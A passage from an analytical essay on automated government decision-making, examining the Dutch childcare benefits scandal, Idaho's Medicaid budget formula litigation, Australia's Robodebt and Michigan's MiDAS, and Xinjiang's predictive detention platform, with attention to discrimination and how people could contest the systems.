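- They did not decide whether SyRI violated the Convention's rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy.
- They did not order the State to disclose its risk models, because the claimants could ask for them in a separate procedure before the administrative courts.
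- They did not order it to destroy the data it had collected.

The provision that lets agencies pool their data also stayed in force, so the government could introduce another system as long as it explained the model or added safeguards to make up for the secrecy. Lawyers who want to challenge such a system can draw on Amnesty International's (2026) assessment of risk profiling under human rights law, which covers the Dutch search for social fraud, benefit investigations in Denmark and residence permits in France.

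### How the tax office chose childcare claims

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs, with more for those on lower incomes. The tax office pays the money in advance and checks later whether the parents qualified. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, describes how these checks became harsher. In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Frans Weekers, the junior minister responsible, told staff to pursue fraud more vigorously, and the tax office began to check many more applications before it paid.

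A computer model picked out suspicious applications for childcare benefits. It used several dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask the parents for more documents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines the model's purpose as scoring applications by "the risk of inaccuracy", so it predicted mistakes whether or not the parent meant to cheat.

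One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), nationality was a risk factor from the time the tax office introduced the system in 2013. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, established that the tax office had used the indicator at least from March 2016 to October 2018, and ruled that this was discriminatory.

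The tax office also kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. It still had them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Dutch dual nationals are Dutch citizens, so the citizenship indicator should not have counted against them. But inspectors also used second nationalities to decide which families to investigate, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported.

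A self-learning model can produce what Amnesty International calls a "discriminatory loop", much as police patrols do. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and one application in ten contains a mistake in both groups. Staff check 100 of the Dutch applications and 300 of the foreign ones, and find 10 and 30 mistakes. If the model treats every unchecked application as correct, it will rate foreign parents as three times as likely to make mistakes and select even more of them for checks.

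Many parents came under suspicion without being given a risk score. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to find childcare organisations it suspected of arranging fraud. When the team suspected an organisation, officials could stop the allowances of all its customers before investigating them individually. In the best-known case, CAF 11, they stopped the allowances of several hundred families and kept treating them as suspects although investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation. Senior officials later discussed an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, meaning that a fifth of the parents they pursued might be innocent. The inquiry found no data to support either figure.

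### What one missing receipt could cost

If a check turned up an error, the tax office usually set the allowance for the whole year at zero and demanded all of it back, a practice officials called "all or nothing". A missing signature or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution could be enough.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, and the state pays 80% for a cleaner on a low income and 40% for an accountant. Each can prove paying the childminder €9,500 but has lost the receipts for the last €500.

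| | Cleaner | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance received | €8,000 | €4,000 |
| Allowance due on €9,500 of proven costs | €7,600 | €3,800 |
| Repayment in proportion to the gap | €400 | €200 |
| Repayment under "all or nothing" | €8,000 | €4,000 |

The cleaner owes twenty times the value of her missing receipts. The accountant does too, but her debt is half as large and she has more money to pay it. The rule hurt poorer parents more because they had received more in benefits.

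One parent's childcare for 2013 cost €11,891, and the parent proved payments of €11,775.56. Because €115.44 was missing, about 1% of the total, the tax office set the allowance for the entire year at zero. A court overturned this decision in April 2019, but only because the gap was so small and the parent had paid regularly every month.

Parents had to repay in 24 equal instalments, which for the cleaner would be €333 a month. They could ask for a personal plan based on what they could afford, with no further instalments due after two years. But the tax office refused these plans to anyone it suspected of "malice or gross negligence", and rejected about two thirds of requests on that ground. It could seize these parents' cars or force the sale of their homes, usually with no time limit. The label could also disqualify them from debt counselling.

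A memo from February 2016 proposed applying the label automatically to parents who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. The inquiry could not establish whether staff had followed the memo. Under that rule, both parents in the example would be labelled malicious or grossly negligent, though neither would have been if the office had asked only for the €400 and the €200.

The government estimated that between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. It later checked a random sample and found the label unjustified by 2020 standards in 94% of cases, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parent the grounds.

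### Why appeals failed

A parent could object to the tax office, then go to court, and finally appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. This procedure went wrong at every stage, even though it looks fair.

Many parents did not know what they had to answer because the tax office stopped their allowances without giving reasons (NL Times, 2020). A mother who doesn't know that a signature is missing from her contract, for example, cannot send a signed copy. Staff handled objections slowly and were not independent of the colleagues who had made the original decision. The National Ombudsman told the tax office that it had a legal duty to give parents a second chance to hand in documents, but the office did not do this for everyone until 2020.

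Parents who went to court could not count on seeing a complete file. The inquiry found that officials had prepared court files, answers to parliament and responses to freedom of information requests with a particular outcome in mind, so information arrived late, incomplete or not at all.

The courts could have corrected some of this, but the Council of State thought the law left it no choice. Under the law, parents owed the whole amount when a revised advance led to repayment. From 2011 the Council took this to mean that neither the tax office nor a judge could reduce the debt. In 2013 it rejected a woman's plea that repayment would cause her serious financial hardship. The next year it rejected the argument that full recovery violated the right to property, reasoning that an advance was not yet the parent's property. In June 2016 it expressly stated that the tax office could not take account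 of the costs a parent had proved.

It made a few exceptions. In a 2017 case, officials had unlawfully stopped a parent's allowance during the year, and it ruled that she had to prove her costs only for the months before that. But a parent who admitted a gap in her receipts and asked only to repay a proportionate amount would normally lose.

The law had never explicitly required this. In 2009 the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, advised the tax office that it could set a lower allowance when parents had paid only part of their costs, and that it should judge each case on its merits. The lawyer called the stricter reading "arguable". The office chose the stricter reading and defended it in court, and the Council of State accepted it. When Weekers wanted to be more lenient in 2012, his officials told him that the Council's latest ruling left no other legal option, although the office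 had helped to create that precedent.

On 23 October 2019 the Council changed its interpretation, although the law was the same. It now relied on another provision, which makes the allowance depend on the cost of childcare, and held that officials could count the part a parent had paid. The tax office had argued that this would lead parents to overstate their costs and gamble on avoiding a check, because they would lose only the excess if caught. The Council accepted that deterrence mattered but thought it did not justify taking back the whole allowance. The office could also have fined people who overstated their costs on purpose, without punishing those who had lost a receipt.

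Parents could go to court, but for years the judges believed they had no power to help. They considered whether a parent had proved all her costs, not why the office had chosen to check her. Even a parent who somehow found out that her nationality had raised her risk score would have had to produce the missing receipts.

### The model, the law and the officials

The model helped determine which parents got into trouble, but the repayment rules made the consequences ruinous. If the tax office had kept the model and asked parents to repay only the unproven part, an honest mistake would have cost the cleaner €400. Foreign parents would still have faced more checks than Dutch ones, which is discrimination and a burden in itself. If the office had instead picked applications by lottery and kept "all or nothing", nationality would no longer have affected who was checked, but parents with small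 errors would still have owed thousands of euros.

Lawmakers share the blame for those rules. In 2004 the Council of State's advisory department, which comments on bills, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused because the office had so many payments to process that it needed to work like a machine, and parliament passed the law without the clause.

Officials chose the strict reading, stopped the allowances of whole groups and accused parents of malice without evidence. They also had a financial motive, because the office received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered this sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the next section covers, caused similar damage without trying to predict who would cheat.

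The model and the rules also made each other worse. Childcare allowance has so many conditions that honest parents easily make mistakes, and a model trained to find mistakes could do that well without finding much fraud. Staff who checked the applications it selected would often find something wrong, which seemed to confirm that the parent was suspect. The model might have looked accurate when measured by errors found, even while almost all the accusations of malice were baseless.

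### Findings, fines and compensation

The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and held lawmakers and judges responsible along with the tax office. It wrote that for years "parents never had a chance". The government resigned the next month as a gesture of responsibility for the scandal, in which officials had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021).

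A broader inquiry into fraud policy followed, and the House of Representatives published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in 2024. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), stricter laws had led agencies to punish innocent mistakes, while budget cuts and digital forms left people with less help avoiding them. Authorities removed hundreds of children from their homes as a result of the childcare scandal.

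The first parliamentary inquiry did not examine the use of nationality in risk profiles, which the data protection authority had already investigated. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). In April 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of 270,000 possible fraudsters, including some of the childcare parents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). The list often contained wrong details, and managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

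The regulator proved discrimination that no parent could have shown from her own file. But a fine against a ministry only moves money within the government, and parents needed compensation.

After the 2020 inquiry the government promised every affected family at least €30,000. It has since paid many parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources put the number of these parents at 20,000 or more. At €30,000 each, the payments total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra claims delayed help for real victims. The finance ministry is not asking for the money back.

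The government's letter to parliament, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), reports that officials had finished almost all the individual assessments by early 2026. Parents whose losses were larger than the standard payment can claim more, and the government wants to make them all an offer by the end of 2027. They can list their losses on a government website or tell their story to SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien started, which then works out an amount. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH settles about 300 claims a month and needs to settle at least 675 to finish in time.

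Four out of five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long as the website. They may want someone to hear them out, which the tax office never did. Enneking (2026) reported in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that in October the government proposed a law to set clearer steps and deadlines for the support that parents receive.

The children's cases are further behind. The government had promised to review the files of all the children whom authorities had removed from their homes, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that it would not do so for now. But in a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the Hague District Court held the State liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. The MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have since questioned the junior finance minister about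 the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

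## Care budgets in Idaho and automated debts in Australia

Dutch parents spent years appealing to judges who believed the law left them no choice. Disabled adults in Idaho had more success challenging a formula that predicted the cost of their care, which a federal judge ruled violated due process. In Australia, under the Robodebt scheme, the government told hundreds of thousands of people to repay benefits because it had miscalculated their income. Idaho's formula predicted future costs, while Robodebt's demands were based on claims about past income, so comparing the two cases tests whether predictions are harder to contest than accusations.

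### How Idaho set a care budget

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for some disabled people to live at home instead of in an institution. In Idaho about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities chose this. Every year an assessor visited them, spoke to a guardian or relative, and filled in a six-page form about the help they needed with tasks such as eating, dressing and using the toilet. Software turned the answers into a budget, the most that Medicaid would normally pay for their services that year.

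According to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals ruling in the case, the software was a statistical model for predicting a person's needs. It worked much like the invented city's point system, but in dollars:

budget = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here c is a constant that everyone starts with, each x is an answer from the assessment, and each w is the amount that answer adds or subtracts. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho gives the example of a woman called K.C., whose constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before it adjusted for her other answers.

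A state employee had used statistical software to set the weights, based on how earlier participants' spending varied with their answers. K.C.'s budget was therefore a prediction of what Medicaid would spend on someone like her. Past spending is an imperfect guide to need, because a person whose budget was too small would have spent little even if they needed more.

In July 2011 the state revised the formula. It added the variable for living situation, changed the other weights, stopped counting whether a person needed help to move around, and cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The new variable could add money back, but many people's budgets fell sharply that autumn. Eppink (2023) described several cases to the U.S. Senate in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*. Christie Mathwig, who lived in a rural area prone to wildfires and could not leave her house or take her medicines without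 help, lost 21% of her budget. The budget of Matthew S., a 40-year-old man, fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services shrank.

The letters gave people the new figure and said it came from their assessment and case file, but did not explain why it had gone down.

### Opening the spreadsheet

Ritchie Eppink, then a legal aid lawyer, wrote to ask how the state had calculated the budgets. The state's lawyers replied that the method was a trade secret. In January 2012 Eppink helped some of the people affected sue, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the method. It was an Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells.

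The judge also restored the earlier budgets until the state could give people proper notice. The state argued that lowering a budget took nothing from anyone until officials refused a particular service. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2015 because the budget capped the services a person could receive. The ruling matters for other scoring systems because agencies often argue that a score is only a preliminary step.

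The formula was hard to understand even after the plaintiffs had it. Eppink questioned officials under oath about why the budgets had dropped, and each referred him to someone else, until the referrals led back to where they started. The plaintiffs had to hire a statistician, a specialist in how Medicaid allocates money and an expert on developmental disability.

They found that the state had built the formula from poor data. It started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nobody in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. Of the 998 records that the state finally loaded, the software could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. (The ruling says that 66% went unused, which seems to leave out the 1,300 that the state discarded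 at the start.)

The state answered that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. Judge B. Lynn Winmill thought that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. Records missing at random only make the estimates less precise, but if records for one kind of person go missing more often, the weights can be wrong however many records remain. The state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented because its record-keeping had changed.

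Officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but Winmill replied that hundreds of people could still have too little. Before the state stopped letting staff reconsider budgets, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with inadequate budgets were probably more likely to ask for a review, so the error rate among all participants was probably lower. Even so, the high rate of corrections was a reason to keep the reviews.

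The state knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. A manager testified that the state had intended to test the formula regularly but received legal advice to stop during the lawsuit.

### What the judge required

Winmill's ruling of March 2016 applied the *Mathews* factors to each part of the process.

- **Reasons.** The judge rejected the state's third attempt at a notice. It let an assessor tick a box for changes she had "observed or verified" without explaining how she had verified them, so a person might learn that his speech had supposedly improved but not who had said so.
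- **Standards.** Staff could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, but no law or regulation defined the phrase. One manager testified that she used her own judgement. The judge ordered the state to define it and to list the documents a person would need.
- **Evidence.** Assessors scored people in a 20-page booklet, then copied the scores by hand onto three worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but the state kept the booklet out of appeal hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Winmill wrote that participants must be able to use the relevant pages, under a confidentiality order if necessary.
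- **Help.** The state counted 859 participants who had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. Asked how it made sure that such people could appeal, a manager said, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The judge told the state to find someone competent who had agreed to help before it confirmed a cut.
- **Reliability.** The formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, and this violated due process in itself.

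The ruling on reliability goes beyond *Goldberg*, which lists the requirements of a fair hearing. Under Winmill's reasoning, a state can give a person notice, reasons and a hearing and still violate the Constitution by starting from an unreliable model. This mattered in Idaho because hearing officers could not change a budget and could only send the case back to the department.

The judge did not object to predicting care costs, and said he was not requiring perfection. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a better formula and to test it regularly. He rejected the claim that budget limits discriminated against people with developmental disabilities. He did not decide whether the cuts would force any particular plaintiff into an institution.

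### What it took to win

The Idaho plaintiffs had a lawyer willing to sue, access to the code, experts who could read it, and a class action. Eppink told the Senate that the experts cost more than $40,000 and that the lawyers and paralegals worked more than 2,000 hours. In 2016 Winmill ordered the state to pay about $400,000 of the legal costs. Few Medicaid recipients could have begun such a case without lawyers prepared to wait years for their fees.

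Without the class action, the state could have restored the plaintiffs' budgets and kept the formula for everyone else. The class action also suited the evidence, because discarded records and uncalibrated weights affect every participant.

Stewart proposes a simpler right that might have helped people before they reached court. They could run a decision system with changed inputs and see how the result changes, without seeing how the system works inside. In Idaho, a guardian who thought the assessor had underestimated a man's need for help with the toilet could have changed "assistance" to "total support", seen the difference in dollars, and decided whether the mistake was worth an appeal. This would not have revealed the missing region in the data.

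In a similar case, Arkansas began in 2016 to use an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to allocate hours of home care to about 8,000 people. The hours of those who sued fell by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a 2017 decision in which the state's highest court kept a temporary block on the cuts. During the lawsuit, Legal Aid of Arkansas discovered that the vendor's failure to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy had reduced the hours of hundreds of people, The Markup (2020) reported. But the judge who ordered the state to stop using the algorithm in May 2018 did so because the public had not had adequate notice of the change, not because of these errors, according to the Associated Press (2018).

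*How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), by the American disability rights organisation DREDF, includes both grounds among its three main arguments against such tools: they violate due process, the state skipped the public consultation that new rules require, or the cuts push people into institutions. The consultation argument is often the easiest to prove, because lawyers need only show what the state failed to publish. But a state can also easily fix that failure by publishing the same algorithm properly.

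Idaho still had no good formula after the plaintiffs won in court. In a settlement that Winmill approved in January 2017, the state agreed to replace the old one, aiming to finish by 2019. It chose an assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the manual, although Eppink testified that the manual was on sale for $130. When Winmill ruled that participants must have access in some cases, the publisher withdrew from Idaho. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), Winmill held the state in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline, though he acknowledged its serious efforts. He added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements like this one.

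The Idaho Legislature's January 2026 briefing, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview*, describes the work as "back to square one". But the participants are much better off than in 2011. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, their budgets stay at the highest level they have had since July 2011 until a new system is ready, and Medicaid pays trained people to help them appeal.

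### Robodebt and income averaging

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. Employers reported yearly totals to the tax office. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing the two records after spreading the yearly total evenly over the fortnights.

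Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no income. She correctly reports earning nothing. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that a recipient can earn A$100 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. (The real rules were a little more complicated.)

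| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight at work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over all 13 | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She received A$6,500 and was entitled to all of it, but the calculation produces a debt of A$5,850. Both the tax office's figure and hers are correct. The error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight, which is least likely to be true of the people who need such benefits, because they are between jobs or in casual work.

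### Disproving the debt

By law, the government had to establish that a debt existed before it could recover one, but in practice Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt. The department asked people to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, and if they did not reply or could not supply the details, it used the average. It had the power to ask employers for payroll records, but it left recipients to find their own.

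The woman in the example could clear herself with 13 payslips for A$2,000 each, which account for the whole A$26,000 and show that she earned nothing in the fortnights she was on benefit. But the department was asking about income from years earlier. If she had lost three payslips, A$6,000 would remain unexplained, and she might not be able to get copies if her former employer had closed. Someone who had moved house might never see the letter, and the system treated a failure to reply much like an admission. In 2016 parliament also abolished a six-year limit on recovering such debts in court, which gave people a reason to keep their payslips indefinitely.

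Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that came to power in 2022, puts the number of victims above 500,000.

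Some people successfully challenged their debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging did not establish a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous tribunal decisions of this kind. Each decision cancelled or sent back only one person's debt. The department did not appeal, so no court had to decide in these cases whether the method was lawful. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people who received debt letters could not cite them.

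In 2018, outside lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that income averaging alone could not support a debt, but the department left the advice in draft and the scheme continued.

The practice ended only after test cases. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department reduced it to zero before a judge could rule. Deanna Amato sued next, after officials seized her tax refund to recover a debt calculated by averaging. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Days later it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared that the demand had no valid basis.

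### The Royal Commission and compensation

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence from mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

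The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address many of the ways in which correct objections had gone unheeded. The commission said agencies should pause recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows them to continue. They should finalise legal advice, or record why they have not, within three months. The tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions on social security. Where agencies automate decisions, they should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

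The government had settled a class action in November 2020 for about A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, money the government had no right to. Compensation came to A$112 million, less than A$280 each if more than 400,000 people had shared it equally. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and the class action's lawyers reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

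### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, an automated system that accused people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks. The system also sent people an online questionnaire, often through accounts they no longer checked, and could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. It later reviewed 22,427 findings made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In 2022 Michigan's highest court allowed victims to sue for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

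A 1988 US federal law bars agencies from cutting off benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* explains this law and argues that such rules have little effect unless somebody sues.

### Was the prediction harder to contest?

A judge froze Idaho's cuts within weeks, whereas Robodebt continued for more than four years. The argument about unfalsifiable predictions implies that Robodebt should have been easier to challenge, because it made claims about past income that payslips could disprove. Idaho's formula made a prediction about the coming year, and Matthew S. could not prove in advance that $34,000 would be too little.

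Eppink and the experts showed that records were missing, that nobody had tested the formula and that staff raised most of the budgets they reviewed. They did not have to prove anything about the future, because these were all facts about the past. The state held the documents. Their challenge was close to the hearing that Crawford and Schultz proposed, in which people challenge how an organisation reached its prediction.

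Delay also cost the state money in Idaho, because participants kept their care during the litigation, whereas in Australia it cost the people with debts, who often had to repay while they were still looking for payslips. Robodebt also produced hundreds of thousands of separate debts, so the department could cancel a debt when someone challenged it and leave the method in place.

Idaho's predictions were easier to contest than a bail score, though, because its formula estimated the cost of meeting needs that a doctor or a relative could already describe. A man with cerebral palsy who needs help washing this year will probably need it next year too, whereas a bail score predicts what a defendant will choose to do. Errors are also easier to see in Idaho, since people visibly go without care when the formula underestimates their needs, while a wrongful detention leaves no comparable sign that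 the prediction was wrong. The Idaho case therefore shows that people can contest some predictions successfully, and it supports requiring agencies to test all of them, but it doesn't give a defendant a better way to challenge a sound model that is wrong about him.

### Results that staff cannot change

Staff who know a person can sometimes correct a result that does not fit that person, but some agencies forbid this. After the Arkansas judge stopped the algorithm in 2018, the state could not return to nurses' judgement. A federal Medicaid official wrote that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

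There is a case for setting care hours by a fixed rule. Two nurses may give the same patient different hours, and a patient who gets fewer cannot inspect a nurse's reasoning any more than an algorithm's. A fixed rule at least gives the same hours to people with the same answers. But it does so even when their needs differ, and without discretion nobody who visits them can adjust the hours.

Australia adopted a rule of this kind after Robodebt. Its Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for older people's care at one of eight ongoing levels, from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. Assessors visit the person and enter their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose rules determine the level. When the programme began, assessors could not override the result, even if they thought it was plainly too low.

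The programme lets an older person ask for a review of the decision, as the Royal Commission recommended for automated decisions. The commission's recommendation does not mention letting staff override a result. The person must therefore notice that the level is wrong and appeal, as people did in Idaho, but many who need this care are ill or have dementia.

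## Detention by prediction in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, police have sent people to camps after a computer system flagged them, without bringing them before a judge. The Idaho plaintiffs, by contrast, could get a judge to make the state disclose its spreadsheet. Most of the people detained in Xinjiang were Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, or members of other Turkic Muslim groups. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the government was holding up to one million people.

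The system is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it through a subsidiary. In March 2016 CETC announced a government contract for a program that would combine data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the platform, and hired a Berlin security company, Cure53, to reverse-engineer it. The engineers could not log in or see the central computer, so the app shows what officials had to look for but not exactly how the computer chose people. Two leaks provide some of the missing information: secret bulletins about the platform from June 2017, and a list of more than 2,000 detainees.

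### What raised a flag

The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detected nearby phones, and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card. Officials added more data during home visits, including people's height, blood type and the colour of their car.

The app had a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention. They included people who:

- had stopped using a smartphone;
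- did not socialise with neighbours and seldom used the front door;
- used an abnormal amount of electricity;
- collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm";
- did not take part in activities organised by the local government or the Communist Party.

Officials also had to check phones for 51 "suspicious" internet tools, mostly foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp and software for bypassing censorship. Using them was not a crime under Chinese law. Police anywhere might want to look into one of the 36 types of person, someone who knew welding and how to make explosives, but most of the types had no clear connection with terrorism.

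Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, an official had to find out why. Such a rule has no weights or reference group, and it does not estimate how often the people who trigger it turn violent. Officials may also have used scores. Slashdot's *US Tech Companies Enabled the Surveillance and Detention of Hundreds of Thousands*, a summary of an Associated Press investigation, mentions risk scores out of 100.

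The regional Party committee's bulletins show how wide a search could be. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) listed 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) described a search of 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app known abroad as Zapya. The search picked out 40,557 of them for reasons such as a link to an unofficial imam, and local officials had three days to report on their checks.

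### From flag to camp

An official received a flagged person's details through the app and visited the person or their relatives. The official might search the person's phone, then chose an explanation from a menu, which for high electricity use included new appliances, renovation work and "no explanation", and recorded whether police should investigate further. Officials then considered the person's "general performance" and other information to decide whether to detain them.

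The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the results for four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
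| Held as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| Total flagged | 24,412 | |

About 22 people went to a camp for each person police held as a criminal suspect. The phrase "temporarily unable to be detained" suggests that officials expected to hold most of the others too. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletins in 2019, along with a manual for running the camps. The manual set a minimum stay of one year, although some former detainees got out sooner.

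The bulletin also lists problems with the data. Some of the people had moved away, and others had died but someone else was using their documents. The committee described people who were hard to check as "risks within risks" and ordered officials to track them down. A gap or contradiction in the records was itself a reason for suspicion in Xinjiang, whereas in the invented city a clerical error could add a point to a man's score.

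Some people tried to explain themselves. One man had WhatsApp on his phone because he had bought the phone abroad with the app already installed. Officials asked for a receipt, which his wife sent him, but they took him to a camp shortly afterwards. The receipt supported his explanation, but no rule required officials to drop a case when the explanation was good.

The detainee list that Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed usually gives the reason for each detention in a sentence or two. Officials detained a woman, whom the analysts call Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When the analysts rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. The calls were real, so Ms. T had no false record to correct; having a sister abroad counted against her. Other people on the list had studied the Quran without permission in the 1980s,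 gone on a trip without telling officials, or been "born after the 1980s". Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but did not accuse any of those people of committing, planning or supporting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done.

The list comes from one part of Aksu prefecture and from an anonymous source, but there is good reason to think it is genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and two of its nearly 200 identity numbers matched a government blacklist.

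China's constitution says that prosecutors or a court must approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part. Police and other officials decided alone, and the people they detained had no lawyer and no trial. People also had no formal way to find out what the platform held on them. Under the only standard in the bulletins, anyone whom officials could not clear of suspicion for the moment had to go to "concentrated training". In the notation used earlier, this puts the threshold τ close to zero. A person would have had to prove that she was no danger, which nobody can do.

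Human judgement seldom served as a safeguard. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local quotas had led colleagues to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people they thought lazy, and accuse them of extremism. Later, officials grew tired, and if the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and close the case if he said yes. The app let supervisors score officials on the tasks they completed, and officials from ethnic minorities risked detention themselves if they seemed disloyal.

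### The Chinese government's account

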